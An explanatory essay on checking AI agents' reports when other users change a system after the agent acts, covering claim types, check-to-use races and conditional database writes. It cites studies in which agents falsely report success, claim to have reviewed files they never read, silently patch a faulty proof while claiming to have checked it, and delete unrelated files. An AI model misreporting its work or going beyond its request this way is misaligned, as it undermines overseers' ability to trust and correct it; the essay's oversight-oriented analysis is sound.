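# Checking an AI agent's claims when the system has changed since it acted

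## The problem: an action, a report and a later check

An AI agent is an AI model that acts on a software system through tools and then reports on what it did. It might change a customer's order or repair a failing database. An overseer, who may be a person or another program, has to decide whether the report is true. Looking at the system works well if nothing else has changed it since the agent acted. In a working business something usually has, because customers log in, clerks correct typing errors, scheduled programs clean up overnight, and other agents work on the same data. If the agent acted at ten and the overseer looks at noon, the system may no longer show what the agent did.

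Definitions of "agent" differ in how much independence they require. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI that makes plans, works through tasks of several steps and acts on its environment with little or no human oversight. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of the field, stress that the model is only one part of an agent. Another part is the harness, ordinary software around the model that feeds it instructions, manages its permissions and passes its actions on. The distinction matters because an agent's report can differ from the facts as a result of what happens between the model and the harness.

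The link between the two is the tool call. To change anything, the model writes a request in a fixed format that names an operation and its details, for instance "update address, order 4471, 12 Mill Lane". Another program reads the request, performs the operation and sends back a result, which the model reads before it continues. *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers from the AI company Anthropic, says, "The model never runs anything on its own." So an agent that reports "I changed the address" has seen only its own request and the result sent back, not the changed address, unless it read the address again afterwards.

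The address is kept in a database, an organised store of data that many people and programs can read and change. Each entry is called a record. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents in a simulated shop whose database holds 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. An order record contains an order number, a customer's identifier and a list of items, such as a blue stainless-steel water bottle at $54.04. The agent has seven tools that write to the database, meaning they change it, and eight that do not.

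Most systems also contain copies of their records, such as a page open on someone's screen or a spreadsheet from last week. The authoritative state is the set of values in the system of record, which the shop will act on. Checking a report against a copy can give the wrong answer even when nobody has changed anything. *What My Checks Missed After an AI Agent Deleted 474 Files*, a personal account of working with agents, describes eight agents that each converted a different collection of files and correctly reported success. None of them updated the shared tracking document with all eight results, so an overseer who relied on it would have doubted eight reports of finished work.

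A plain table of orders holds only the current address, and a new address replaces the old one, while a log keeps a record of what happened. NIST, the US standards institute, defines a log as a record of events in an organisation's systems and networks. Its glossary describes an audit log as a chronological record that includes both accesses to a system and operations on it. Oracle's *Order History Detail* describes a log in order-management software. When a shop employee changes a delivery address, the software keeps the employee's user ID, the date and time it received the change, and the old name and address. Some databases keep two timelines, one for when a fact was true and one for when the database recorded it.

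A verification query reads the system to test a claim, meaning one checkable statement in the agent's report. For order 4471, the query could simply ask for the delivery address. Overseers have reason to check such claims. In the robot-control tests of *RUIBench* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Code ended 82.1% of its failed episodes by claiming completion, and OpenAI's Codex did so in 70.9%. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) finds that the usual fault is claiming too broad an outcome for a real action. Zhu and Cai reserve the word "verifiable" for what an overseer can check with evidence from outside the model's own narrative. A verification query provides such evidence, but it returns the address as it stands when the overseer asks.

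### Five moments and the gaps between them

Every case of this kind has five steps. The agent observes the system, acts on it and reports. The overseer checks, and then someone relies on the result. For example, a warehouse prints a label or a second agent starts the next job.

Suppose a shop asks an agent to change the delivery address on order 4471 to 12 Mill Lane. The agent reads the record at 10:00:00, writes "12 Mill Lane" at 10:00:20 and reports success at 10:00:30. The overseer checks the record at 12:00, and the warehouse prints the order's label some time after that.

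An overseer could approve each action before the agent takes it instead of checking afterward, and Claude Code asks for approval by default. However, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of those prompts and over time stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Many of the approvals were no doubt deserved, but if people click through the prompts, much of the real checking has to happen after the action, when the system has had time to change.

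The system can change even before the agent acts. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that had to book a clinic appointment through a web portal. The portal first showed the session's location, and later in the booking the experimenters' software changed that location without announcing it. Agents could still find the correct location by going back to the page that listed it. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, succeeded on none of 16 tasks. It succeeded on 2 when reminded to re-check the source, and on 15 when the confirmation step displayed the new location. On a different task, approving insurance claims under a limit that changed midway, the same model re-checked without being prompted and got 10 out of 10, so its failure to re-check in the clinic task does not carry over to every task.

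Programmers call the general pattern a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) race. On order 4471, twenty seconds pass between the agent's check and its write. If the customer edits the address at 10:00:10, the agent overwrites that edit without having seen it, and its report that it wrote "12 Mill Lane" is still true.

The gap between acting and reporting is only ten seconds here, but a system can change in less time than that. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) had agents repair faults in realistic business software. For one task, they set up a process outside the agent's reach that restored the database fault about once a second, so no repair could last. The agent still reported the fault resolved in 11 of 17 runs, each time after a test write had succeeded in the brief interval before the fault returned. The evidence was real, but it was out of date by the time the agent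 reported it. On the ordinary version of the task, where nothing undid the repair, the agent fixed the fault and reported it correctly in all 17 runs.

The longest wait comes after the report, and for order 4471 it lasted 1 hour, 59 minutes and 30 seconds. Drift is any change to the system after the moment a claim is about, no matter who makes it, including the overseer. The graders in *Incident-Arena* restarted the affected service or set off the fault's trigger again to see whether each repair would last. Of 1,948 failures, 782 involved a change that was in place when the agent declared itself finished but did not last. A company that needs its software to stay up is right to count those as failures, but they are much weaker evidence that the agent misdescribed what it had done, since the change was there when the agent declared itself finished.

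An overseer's check can become outdated in the same way. *What My Checks Missed After an AI Agent Deleted 474 Files* also describes a project that had sat untouched for about a month, with a note that had correctly listed fourteen repositories (stores of project files) that still needed conversion. A recount that took about two minutes showed that unrelated work had since emptied some of those repositories and that people had created others that weren't on the list. Anyone who used the note to assign agents would have sent some of them to finished work and left new work unassigned. The same problem would arise with order 4471 if the customer changed the address at five past twelve, after the overseer had approved it but before the warehouse printed the label.

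### Order 4471, twice

In the first scenario, the database accepts "12 Mill Lane" at 10:00:20, and the agent's report ten seconds later is true. At 10:40 the customer logs in and changes the address to "9 High Street". At noon the overseer runs the query, sees "9 High Street", and compares it with the agent's report, which gives "12 Mill Lane".

This looks like a false success, a report that a task was completed when the system's state shows it was not. An overseer who concludes this blames an agent that did its job. Worse, the overseer may try to fix the record by changing the address back to 12 Mill Lane, which sends the parcel to an address the customer has already replaced.

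The opposite case starts with the same request and the same tool call, but the write never takes effect. Perhaps the program that runs the tools returned a success message before the database had accepted the change. The agent again reports success at 10:00:30, but this time the report is false. At 10:40 a clerk notices that the order still has the old address and types in "12 Mill Lane". The noon query returns "12 Mill Lane", which matches the agent's report, so the overseer passes the claim.

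| Time | First case | Mirror case |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Agent reads the old address | Agent reads the old address |
| 10:00:20 | Agent's write takes effect: "12 Mill Lane" | Agent's write has no effect; the old address stays |
| 10:00:30 | Agent reports success (true) | Agent reports success (false) |
| 10:40 | Customer enters "9 High Street" | Clerk enters "12 Mill Lane" |
| 12:00 | Overseer sees "9 High Street" | Overseer sees "12 Mill Lane" |
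| Overseer's verdict | Claim false (wrong) | Claim true (wrong) |

No parcel goes astray in the mirror case, but the overseer now has a mistaken belief about the agent, or about the software that carries out its requests. The overseer will probably check the next hundred orders less carefully, and there may be no clerk looking at those.

A more careful overseer would have done no better with the same query, because nothing the record can contain at noon rules out a true report or a false one. "12 Mill Lane" fits a morning when the agent succeeded and nobody touched the order again, but it also fits the morning with the clerk. "9 High Street" could appear if a customer changed the address after the agent's write, whether that write had worked or failed. Even the old address, which looks like the clearest sign of failure, fits a successful write that somebody later reversed. These histories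 are not equally likely, and an overseer who knows how often customers edit their orders could estimate rough odds for them.

*τ-bench* avoids this problem because only the agent can change the database of its simulated shop. The simulated customer can talk to the agent but cannot change an order. Yao and colleagues write each task so that only one final state of the database is correct, and they grade the agent partly by comparing the database at the end of the conversation with that state. The comparison would give the same result a second later or a week later. Zhu and Cai, discussing this benchmark, treat a verified final state across repeated trials as better evidence of success than a persuasive transcript, and they are right for a test in which nothing else can change the database. In a real shop, many others can change a record, so its state at noon reflects all the changes made since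 ten, and the agent may or may not have made any of them.

At noon on both days, the overseer had only the agent's report and one reading of the record. The report was true on the first morning, even though the reading contradicted it, and false on the second, when the reading matched it. What else would the overseer have needed to tell the two mornings apart, and by what time would someone have had to collect it?

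## What an agent's report can claim, and which claims can still be checked later

The evidence the overseer of order 4471 needed at noon depends on exactly what the agent had claimed. The agent sent a request to change the address on both mornings, but on one of them the write had no effect. "I sent the update" would have been true on both mornings, while "I changed the address" was true only on the morning when the write worked. A busy overseer may read both sentences as "the job is done", but checking them requires different evidence because different facts make them true.

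### Six kinds of claim

"I sent the update" describes an event, and it is true if the request left the agent, regardless of what the database then did with it. A record made by the program that received the request can show whether the agent sent it. So can the agent's transcript (the saved sequence of its messages, tool calls and results), as long as the harness wrote it and the agent could not edit it. The address on the order a day later can't show whether the agent sent the request, because someone else may have typed it.

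"The address was 12 Mill Lane at 11:00" describes a past state. It is true if the system of record held that value at 11:00, whoever entered it. On the morning when the clerk corrected the order at 10:40, this claim was true even though the agent's write had failed. To check it a day later, the overseer needs a copy saved at 11:00 or a database that keeps old values.

Agents more often write something like "the order now ships to 12 Mill Lane", which a customer will take to hold until the parcel leaves. This claims that a state persists, so it is true only if the address stays the same for the whole period. If the customer changes the address again at 10:40, the claim becomes false through no fault of the agent. Checking the address the next day shows only what it is at that moment, and even if two checks match, somebody could have changed the address and changed it back between them. The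 overseer needs the record's full history over the period, and must first decide when the period ends. For a delivery address, a sensible end is when the label is printed.

Claims about causes are harder to check. Suppose the shop's label program kept rejecting order 4471, the agent corrected the address, and the label printed. The agent reports, "My change fixed it." The printed label doesn't prove that, because somebody may have restarted the label program in the same minute. A day later, the overseer could enter the old address in a test copy of the program and see whether the program still rejects it. A rejection would be good evidence for the agent's claim if nobody has updated the program in the meantime, and a saved error message that names the old postcode would strengthen it.

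A process claim is about how the agent worked. If order 4471 comes with forty files of emails and delivery notes, the agent might report, "I read every file before I changed the address." The claim is true if the contents of all forty files reached the model before it changed the address. Inspecting the files the next day will not show whether the agent read them, because reading a file normally doesn't change its contents. The overseer needs the transcript or a log of file accesses and, if people have edited the files since, needs to know which version of each one the agent saw.

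"Nothing else changed" is the hardest of the six claims to confirm, because a single stray edit makes it false and spot checks can miss that edit. The overseer could compare complete copies of the database from before and after the agent's work, but a copy made a day later also contains a day of other people's edits. The agent can't know the claim is true either, since it sees only what it asked to see. "I changed nothing else" is a narrower claim, and an overseer could settle it with a complete log of writes that records who made each one. Overseers have some reason to ask for that log, because *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that received harmless requests and sometimes also deleted unrelated files or rewrote settings the user had never mentioned.

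### Stable properties

Some claims can remain true after a day of other people's edits. Chandy and Lamport's *Distributed Snapshots* (1985) gives a definition that helps identify them. The paper studies systems of programs that exchange messages and have no common clock, and it calls a property stable if, once true, it stays true. Formally, a property y, which is either true or false of any system state S, is stable if y(S) implies y(S′) for every state S′ reachable from S. One of the paper's examples is "computation has terminated".

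The claim "The shop has emailed the customer about order 4471" is stable because, once true, it stays true whatever happens later, whereas "The customer's inbox is empty" becomes false when the next message arrives.

If a stable property held at ten, it still holds at noon. An overseer who finds at noon that it does not hold can therefore conclude that an agent that claimed it at ten was wrong. Finding that it does hold is weaker evidence, because a clerk may have sent the email at 10:40. Chandy and Lamport make the same point about their procedure for detecting stable properties, which runs while the system keeps changing. A positive answer means that the property holds when the procedure ends, and a negative answer means that it did not hold when the procedure began. For an unstable property such as the empty inbox, a late check can neither prove nor disprove the agent's claim, so the overseer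 can only judge how probable it is.

Adding detail to the claim removes much of this weakness. "The agent sent message 881 at 10:00:25" specifies one message, one sender and one time. Someone who checks a trustworthy record at noon, or a week later, can still confirm that the agent sent that message at 10:00:25, and cannot mistake an email from the clerk for it.

The evidence for a fact can disappear even though the fact stays true. It will always be true that the shop sent the email, but someone can delete the copy in the "Sent" folder, so "the Sent folder contains the email" is not stable. The 1985 definition is about the state of the system, and a past event is part of that state only if the system keeps a record of it. Similarly, if the address was 12 Mill Lane at 10:00:21, that will always be true, but a plain table of orders keeps no record of it after the address is changed.

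Suppose the agent refunds $40 on order 4471 at 10:05, and the shop's fraud team reverses the refund at 15:00. The claim "The customer has the $40" is not stable, because it became false after about five hours. "The agent issued a refund" stays true, but an overseer who looks only at the customer's balance the next day will see the same figure as if the agent had done nothing.

Chandy and Lamport met this difficulty with one of their own examples, "the system is deadlocked", which means that programs are waiting for one another and none can continue. They concede that this is not strictly stable, because somebody can break the deadlock and restart the work. Their remedy was to number the phases of the work and ask whether the kth phase has ended. A restart begins a new phase, so it remains true that the old one ended. A shop can number its refunds in the same way. "Refund 1 on order 4471 went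 out at 10:05" remains true after the reversal at 15:00, which gets its own entry. An overseer who looks up refund 1 finds both entries and has no reason to blame the agent.

The unstable claim still matters, because the customer cares about having the $40. An agent that reported only permanent facts would be easy to check but not very useful. A good report on the refund would give the numbered event, which the overseer can look up later, along with the balance and the time the agent read it.

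### How often claims about state are false

A website login may not last either, and sometimes the agent itself ends it. A developer gave a browser agent, built on the model Llama-3.3-70B, a username and password for a practice website. The site shows a "Login" link to visitors and a "Logout" link to logged-in users. In a typical failed run, the agent entered both details, clicked the login button and correctly noted that the Logout link meant success. Then it clicked the Logout link, which logged it out. Its final report was, "Login link is present, indicating a successful login." Of its 89 attempts at this task, 34 ended with a false report of success. An agent built on a different model, Mistral Small, saw the same Logout link and stopped without clicking it.

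The agent read the page correctly. It had logged in, so a claim that it had done so would have been true, and someone could have confirmed it the next day if the site kept a log. The report was also right that the page showed a Login link. But the link was there because the agent had undone its own work, and the agent took it as proof that the work had succeeded. An overseer who checked only whether the agent had described the page correctly would have accepted the report.

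Other agents also keep going after they have succeeded. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models jobs in simulated homes, such as turning on a lamp, and scored the state of the home separately from the model's final report. One model, InternVL3.5-38B, reached the required state in 399 of 1,000 episodes, but in 201 of those it used up its remaining steps without reporting anything. For each of the ten models the team studied most closely, between 65% and 88% of false reports of success came when the model had made no progress towards the goal. Nobody else had changed the home, so these reports were already false when the model made them.

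The largest count of such reports in customer service comes from *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026). It uses τ²-bench, the successor to *τ-bench*, with simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a phone company. Advani collected 9,876 published runs by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The agent failed in 1,730 of them, meaning the system did not end in the state the task required. Advani counted a failure as a false success if the agent's last message had a phrase such as "successfully" or "has been" and no phrase such as "I cannot". There were 616 of these, or 36% of the failures. A human reader checked a sample of 100 and agreed with the label on 92.

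| Setting | Runs | Failed runs | False successes, as a share of failed runs | Could the simulated customer act on the system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | No |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | No |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | Yes |

These are shares of failed runs, but an overseer who has just read "your refund has been processed" doesn't yet know whether the run failed. The share of success reports that are false is more useful to them. If all 8,146 successful runs ended with a claim of success, about 7% of all success claims were false. On the same assumption, the share was about 12% for the airline and the shop together, and under half a percent for the phone company.

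The obvious explanation for the gap is that the phone company's customers could see for themselves whether the repair had worked. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gave the simulated telecom customer a simulated phone and 30 tools, half for reading its state and half for changing it. The customer could switch off airplane mode, look at the status bar and tell the agent that there was still no signal, which made a false claim of success hard to maintain. Advani treats the gap as an observation, not proof of a cause, because there was only one setting of this type and it produced only 15 false successes.

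The settings also differ in how they are graded and how their tasks were made. The telecom grader tests particular conditions, such as whether the phone has service, while the airline and shop graders keep *τ-bench*'s comparison of the whole database. A program generated the telecom tasks and confirmed that each one had a working solution. The airline and shop tasks come from *τ-bench*, and some of the originals had mistakes. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for the original airline test lists problems in 24 of its 50 tasks, including wrong answer keys. *SABER* (2025) gives the example of shop tasks that tell the agent to "pay with the credit card" when the customer has several on file.

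An agent that picks the wrong card and reports "your payment has been processed" has made a true claim about an event. The grader still fails the run, and the message's wording makes it count as a false success. According to *MAD-OPD* (2026), a later release of the benchmark contains more than 75 corrections to the airline and shop tasks, but Advani does not state which release the runs used. Some of the 616 may therefore be accurate reports of work that failed for another reason. This may explain part of the difference between 3% and 47%, but probably not all of it.

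A shop could try to catch false successes without querying the database by having another AI model read the transcript and judge whether the agent had finished. Advani tested this with five models and five wordings of the question, and scored the judges by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a judge finds a randomly chosen false success more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. A judge that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

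None of the five judges scored above 0.65. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.640 when Advani removed the agent's closing message from the transcript. It scored 0.632 when given the full task, with the actions the grader expected. The judges tended to believe confident language, whether or not the work had succeeded. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so current ones may well do better.

A much simpler program, trained to recognise the word patterns of false successes, scored about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training. The tenth of runs it flagged as most suspicious included 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half of the flagged runs were real successes, though, and the program does not check the database. It is still a reasonable way to choose which orders to check first.

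Advani also reports a much higher figure from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated email, payment and shopping apps. The agent records "success" or "fail" in a database when it finishes, so the label doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the agent's prose. Of 1,879 failed runs with such a record, 1,425 (75.8%) were marked "success". But the models were GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, all much older than the ones in the τ²-bench runs, so the figure should not be taken to describe agents in late 2026.

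The rates look lower in real use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* finds severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding-agent sessions. In Advani's τ²-bench runs, false successes made up 6% of all runs, including the successful ones. The two figures are not directly comparable because the first includes only severe cases, while the second includes any confident wording after a failure.

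### How often claims about process are false

Someone can discover a false claim about an address by looking at the address. But if an agent falsely claims to have read forty files, inspecting the files won't reveal it, because reading them would not have changed them. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces OverclaimBench, a test that compares the agent's report with its transcript.

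In each of the test's five jobs, an agent writes a one-page brief on a large collection of files. One job is to look for security flaws in a billing service's 100 files, another is to vet 240 mathematical proofs, and the largest is to plan a software team's work from 519 documents. Every collection was small enough for each model to take in at once, so no agent had to leave anything out for lack of room. The researchers planted one to four defects in each job's files to see whether the agents would report them.

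Eight of the twelve agents ran on commercial models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-sol and Grok-4.6, each in its company's own command-line program. The other four ran on models with downloadable weights, such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each agent did each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three jobs that involved code, which left 1,140 runs.

The researchers used a very lenient standard, counting a file as touched if the agent's tools had returned even one line that appeared in no other file. Agents still left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). The agent explicitly claimed a complete review in 52.8% of those runs, made no such claim but did not mention the gap in 27.5%, and admitted that it had not covered everything in 19.6%.

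The balance between false claims and silence varied a good deal between models. Grok-4.6 explicitly claimed a complete review in only 10% of its incomplete runs, but left the gap unmentioned in 66%. Claude Opus 5 never left a gap unmentioned, but made a false claim in 59%. An overseer can catch a false claim by testing the report sentence by sentence. If the report leaves the gap unmentioned, there is no sentence to test, so the overseer first has to ask for a statement of what the agent read and then compare it with the transcript.

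Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also missed more of the planted defects (58.2%) than agents that had touched every file (32.4%). Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed the most (76.8%), but their readers knew that something might be missing.

Smyth and colleagues also required six of the agents to hand out parts of the job to subagents, which are further agents working under the first. The average share of files touched rose from 87% to 97%, and incomplete reviews became rarer. But when a review was still incomplete, the final report was misleading, through a false claim or through silence, in 94% of cases, compared with 81% when the agents had to work alone.

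The researchers warn against applying these rates to all agent work. They made the jobs demanding, with large collections and evidence scattered across many files, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. The lenient standard, however, lowers the rates. Of the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines, and none of these counted as an overclaim. If "I read every file" means reading them from beginning to end, the rate of false claims was higher than 52.8%.

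A transcript cannot settle every process claim either. When the researchers gave a model only the file with a defective proof and asked it to sign the proof off, some runs approved it. In those runs, the model wrote a corrected version of the defective step in its report without mentioning the correction, and claimed to have checked the argument line by line. The transcript would support "I read the file", because the whole proof had reached the model. The evidence against "I checked it" was the defective step in the file, which an overseer could still find a day later if nobody had repaired the proof.

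## Races between checking and acting

Most of the false reports in the tests above were already false when the agents made them, and nobody else had changed the system. But even a careful agent can go wrong if somebody changes a record after the agent reads it and before it acts. Programmers knew about this problem decades before AI agents existed, and they have a very good remedy for facts kept in a single database record.

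### A file name that comes to mean a different file

Bishop and Dilger (1996) studied TOCTOU races in UNIX in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*. They define the flaw as a program checking for some characteristic of an object and then acting as if it still holds when it does not.

Their main example is a program that runs with an administrator's powers but saves data for an ordinary user. It should write to a file only if that user could have done so unaided. The program therefore checks whether the user may write to "/tmp/X" and, if so, opens "/tmp/X" and writes. Between those two steps, somebody deletes the file and makes the name "/tmp/X" point to the system's password file. Both steps work correctly, but the program writes to the password file without having checked whether the user may do so.

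Bishop and Dilger identify two conditions for such a race. A later step must depend on an earlier one, with a gap between them, and someone untrusted must be able to change the relevant facts during the gap. The gap is harmless if the file sits in a directory that nobody else can alter. Order 4471 meets both conditions, while the simulated shop in *τ-bench* meets only the first.

UNIX looks up a file name each time a program uses it, so the name can refer to a different file by the time the program writes. When a program opens a file, it also receives a file descriptor, which stays attached to that file whatever happens to the name. A program that opens the file once, then checks and writes through the descriptor, writes to the same file it checked. The descriptor doesn't prevent someone else from changing the file's contents.

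### The agent's race and the overseer's race

The system can change between the agent's observation and its action, which for order 4471 were at 10:00:00 and 10:00:20. It can also change between the overseer's check of the record at noon and the warehouse's printing of the label. Closing one gap does not close the other. In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) found approvals in simulated systems that were correct when checked but invalid by the time they were used, with no attacker involved.

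An agent can honestly report a value that has gone out of date while it was reasoning. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked ten open-source browser agents for the current price of Apple shares on Yahoo Finance and of Bitcoin on CoinMarketCap. Both pages update every few seconds, while an agent typically needs 5 to 15 seconds per reasoning step. All ten agents gave an outdated price on both sites.

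The researchers count these as failures, even though the agent copied a real number from the right page. This is a demanding standard, since a person reading the price out over the telephone would sometimes fail too. If the agent reports "Bitcoin is at" that price, the claim is false by the time anyone reads it, and an overseer who looks at the page will find a different figure. Including the time it read the page makes the report a claim about a past state, which stays true and which the overseer can check against a price history. Someone about to buy based on the report still needs a newer price.

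### How often agents act on old information

Opportunities for a race are very common. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) took simulated banking, travel and office tasks from an existing test collection and dropped those with fewer than two tool calls, which have no gap between calls. They read through the correct sequence of calls for each of the remaining 66 tasks by hand, and marked a task if an early call read something, such as an inbox or a calendar, and a later call relied on it being unchanged. They marked 56 of the 66. They did not change any data between calls, so this is a count of tasks where a race could happen. The high count is unsurprising, because most useful jobs involve looking at something before changing it.

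Their most effective countermeasure was to combine two tool calls into one. In a simulated version of the messaging program Slack, this cut the average gap between the two calls from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. Nearly all of the original gap was the time the model took to read the first result and write the second request, a step the combined call skips. The process in *Incident-Arena* that restored a database fault about once a second would do so during every 1.70-second gap, but during only about 7% of 0.07-second gaps.

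When two calls are fused, the model can't evaluate the first call's result before the second one runs, so fusing suits decisions that a programmer can write down in advance. Somebody must also know which calls to fuse. When Lilienthal and Hong had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, pick out risky pairs from the tools' descriptions, the resulting monitor caught only 25% of the vulnerable tasks, and 14% when it worked from the agent's own plans. Rewriting users' requests to discourage risky sequences helped even less, reducing the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.

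Jiang and colleagues tested ten agents on 14 cases in which something changed before the agent acted. Nine cases used web pages they had built, and five used real sites. In some cases the layout moved, for instance when a pop-up covered the button the agent meant to press. In others the data changed, for instance when a plane ticket went from $500 to $700 after the agent had decided to buy at under $600. In the rest, something expired, such as a one-time login code. Seven agents failed all 14 cases, and the other three passed only the five layout cases.

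Agents that click at a position on the screen will press whatever has moved there. The three that coped with moving layouts refer to the button itself, much as a file descriptor keeps referring to the same file after the file's name has been given to another. If the button has gone, their action usually fails instead of landing on something else. Referring to the button doesn't help with the plane ticket, where the "buy" button is the same and only the price beside it has changed.

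The researchers timed the changes on their own pages to come after the agent had looked, so their results show that the agents don't notice such changes but are little guide to how often they happen. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of the frequency, using 100 ordinary desktop tasks without deliberate interference. When an agent took screenshots on a fixed schedule, 17.4% of the steps it executed were stale, meaning the action was valid when the agent chose it but not when it ran. This figure is an estimate based on changes to the screen. Adding a small second model that monitored the screen continuously and signalled when the agent should look again reduced the share to 8.3%. The agent's success rate barely changed (66.3% without the second model, 68.0% with it), so most of the stale steps on these tasks probably slowed the agent without deciding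 the outcome.

Jiang and colleagues tried a check immediately before each action. Their software records changes to the page while the model is computing its next action, and cancels the action if any of them could matter. They added it to one of the agents that had failed everything and ran each of the 14 cases ten times, with no failures. Adding a warning about page changes to the agent's instructions had made no measurable difference. This makes sense because a warning doesn't give the model a newer view of the page.

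A gap of about 0.13 seconds remains between the check and the click. When the researchers timed page changes to fall near this gap, a change landed inside it two or three times in 1,000 trials. The software also cancels actions because of harmless changes, such as a new advertisement, and this is the larger drawback. Su and colleagues tested a related method that compares the area around the target just before each click. On web pages that change by themselves, the agent's average success rate was 33.3% with this check and 39.5% without it. Su and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the check's inability to tell a harmless refresh from a change that makes the click wrong.

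### Conditional writes

A database can do something that a browser can't, which is to check and write in one indivisible step. Programmers call this a conditional write, and it leaves no gap at all between the check and the write. For order 4471 it would work like this:

1. The harness reads the order and receives the address together with a version token, here the number 17.
2. The model looks at the address and decides on the new one.
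3. The harness sends a single instruction: set the address to 12 Mill Lane on order 4471 if the order is still at version 17.
4. The database compares the versions. If they match, it writes the address and raises the version to 18, and it lets no other write to that record in between.
5. The database returns the number of records it changed, which is one or none.

If the customer edits the address at 10:00:10, the version rises to 18. Ten seconds later, the agent sends an instruction that applies only to version 17, so the database changes nothing and the customer's edit survives. A conditional write also stops agents from overwriting each other's changes. *S-Bus* (2026) describes two agents that read the same version and each make a sensible change, after which one change silently overwrites the other.

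The number in the last step matters to anyone who relies on an agent's reports, because many databases treat an instruction that raised no error as successful, even if it changed no records. A careless harness could pass this on to the model as "success", and the agent would then report a change that never happened.

It would be simpler to lock the order against other edits while the agent thinks, but the agent may take ten seconds or more, and a shop can't lock a customer's order for that long each time an agent looks at it. Locking is reasonable for a program that decides in a millisecond.

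*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compares the version number with two other possible conditions, using sixteen operations on PostgreSQL, a widely used database. The operations include restarting a failed job, deleting an unused file and granting someone access. In another, an agent is to release a data set for general use. It has read that the data set passed validation, that nobody has released it yet and that policy allows the release, and the record is at version 17.

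| What happens before the agent's write | Condition: nothing anywhere has changed | Condition: this record is still at version 17 | Condition: the facts that matter still hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data set fails validation (version becomes 18) | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Someone updates an audit field in the record (version becomes 18) | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |
| Someone adds a monitoring note elsewhere (version stays 17) | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |

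Only the failed validation makes the release unsafe, so the other two rows are harmless races. In scripted runs, in which a program always proposed the right action, the researchers placed 1,600 harmless changes between the read and the write. Requiring that nothing anywhere had changed blocked 100% of the writes, while the facts condition blocked none. The version condition blocked 80%, because the researchers chose to make four-fifths of the changes in the record itself. It would block far fewer harmless writes in a shop where people mostly edit other records.

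The researchers also placed 1,600 harmful changes in the same position, exactly in the gap between the check and the write. All three conditions stopped every change, but a separate check followed by an ordinary write stopped none. When changes came at random times instead, a separate check let through unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts, because the gap was so short. An overseer could therefore see a separate check work for months and wrongly conclude that it is safe.

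When sixteen programs changed records at random and 70% of those changes were harmless, 77.8% of attempts finished safely under the facts condition and 33.5% under the version condition. Only 3.5% finished safely under the condition that nothing anywhere could change, which makes that condition nearly useless on a busy system.

The facts condition's apparent advantage depends on somebody having listed the right facts. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that their lists left out, such as an approval that expires after the agent reads the record, or a newer data set released in the meantime. The facts condition let through all five in every trial. The other two conditions blocked the three hazards that changed the record but missed the two that involved changes in other tables. Even the condition that nothing "anywhere" had changed missed those two, because the counter behind it did not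 cover those tables.

The version condition protects against unexpected changes within the record, but it causes many needless refusals. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (2026) proposes combining it with a check of the facts. When the version has changed, the system rechecks the facts and uses them to decide whether to act. Suppose an agent is about to refund $80 when someone changes its refund limit. If the new limit is $90, the refund can go ahead, and if it is $50, the system blocks it. This arrangement is sensible, but a program that rechecks the same incomplete list of facts will miss the same hazards.

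If a model rechecks the action after a refusal, the wording of the refusal strongly affects whether it retries. Zheng and colleagues showed models a refusal after a change had made the action unsafe, and counted how often they tried again. The models retried in 48.2% of cases when the notice stated only that the version had changed and came with a possibly outdated copy of the record. They retried in 26.6% of cases when the current record was attached, and in 1.6% when the notice also named the fact that no longer held and gave its current value. The wording matters most under the version condition, because a retry after a fresh read carries the current version number and the database would accept it.

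### Who should hold the version token

In the five steps above, the harness kept the number 17 and the model never had to repeat it. Many tools instead show the model the version number and rely on the model to copy it into its request. Zheng and colleagues compared the two arrangements on 3,456 saved proposals from three models. They found that 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe write when the database used the version the model had written, and none did when it used the version the harness (which the researchers call the "runtime") had recorded at the time of the read.

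The unsafe writes came from copying errors. Suppose an order is at version 17 and the model copies the number as 18. If nobody else changes the order, the numbers don't match and the database rejects the write, which is inconvenient but safe. But if the customer edits the order first, its version rises to 18, the numbers match by accident, and the write replaces an edit the agent never saw. A wrong number is most likely to do damage when someone else has changed the order, which is the situation the check is meant to catch.

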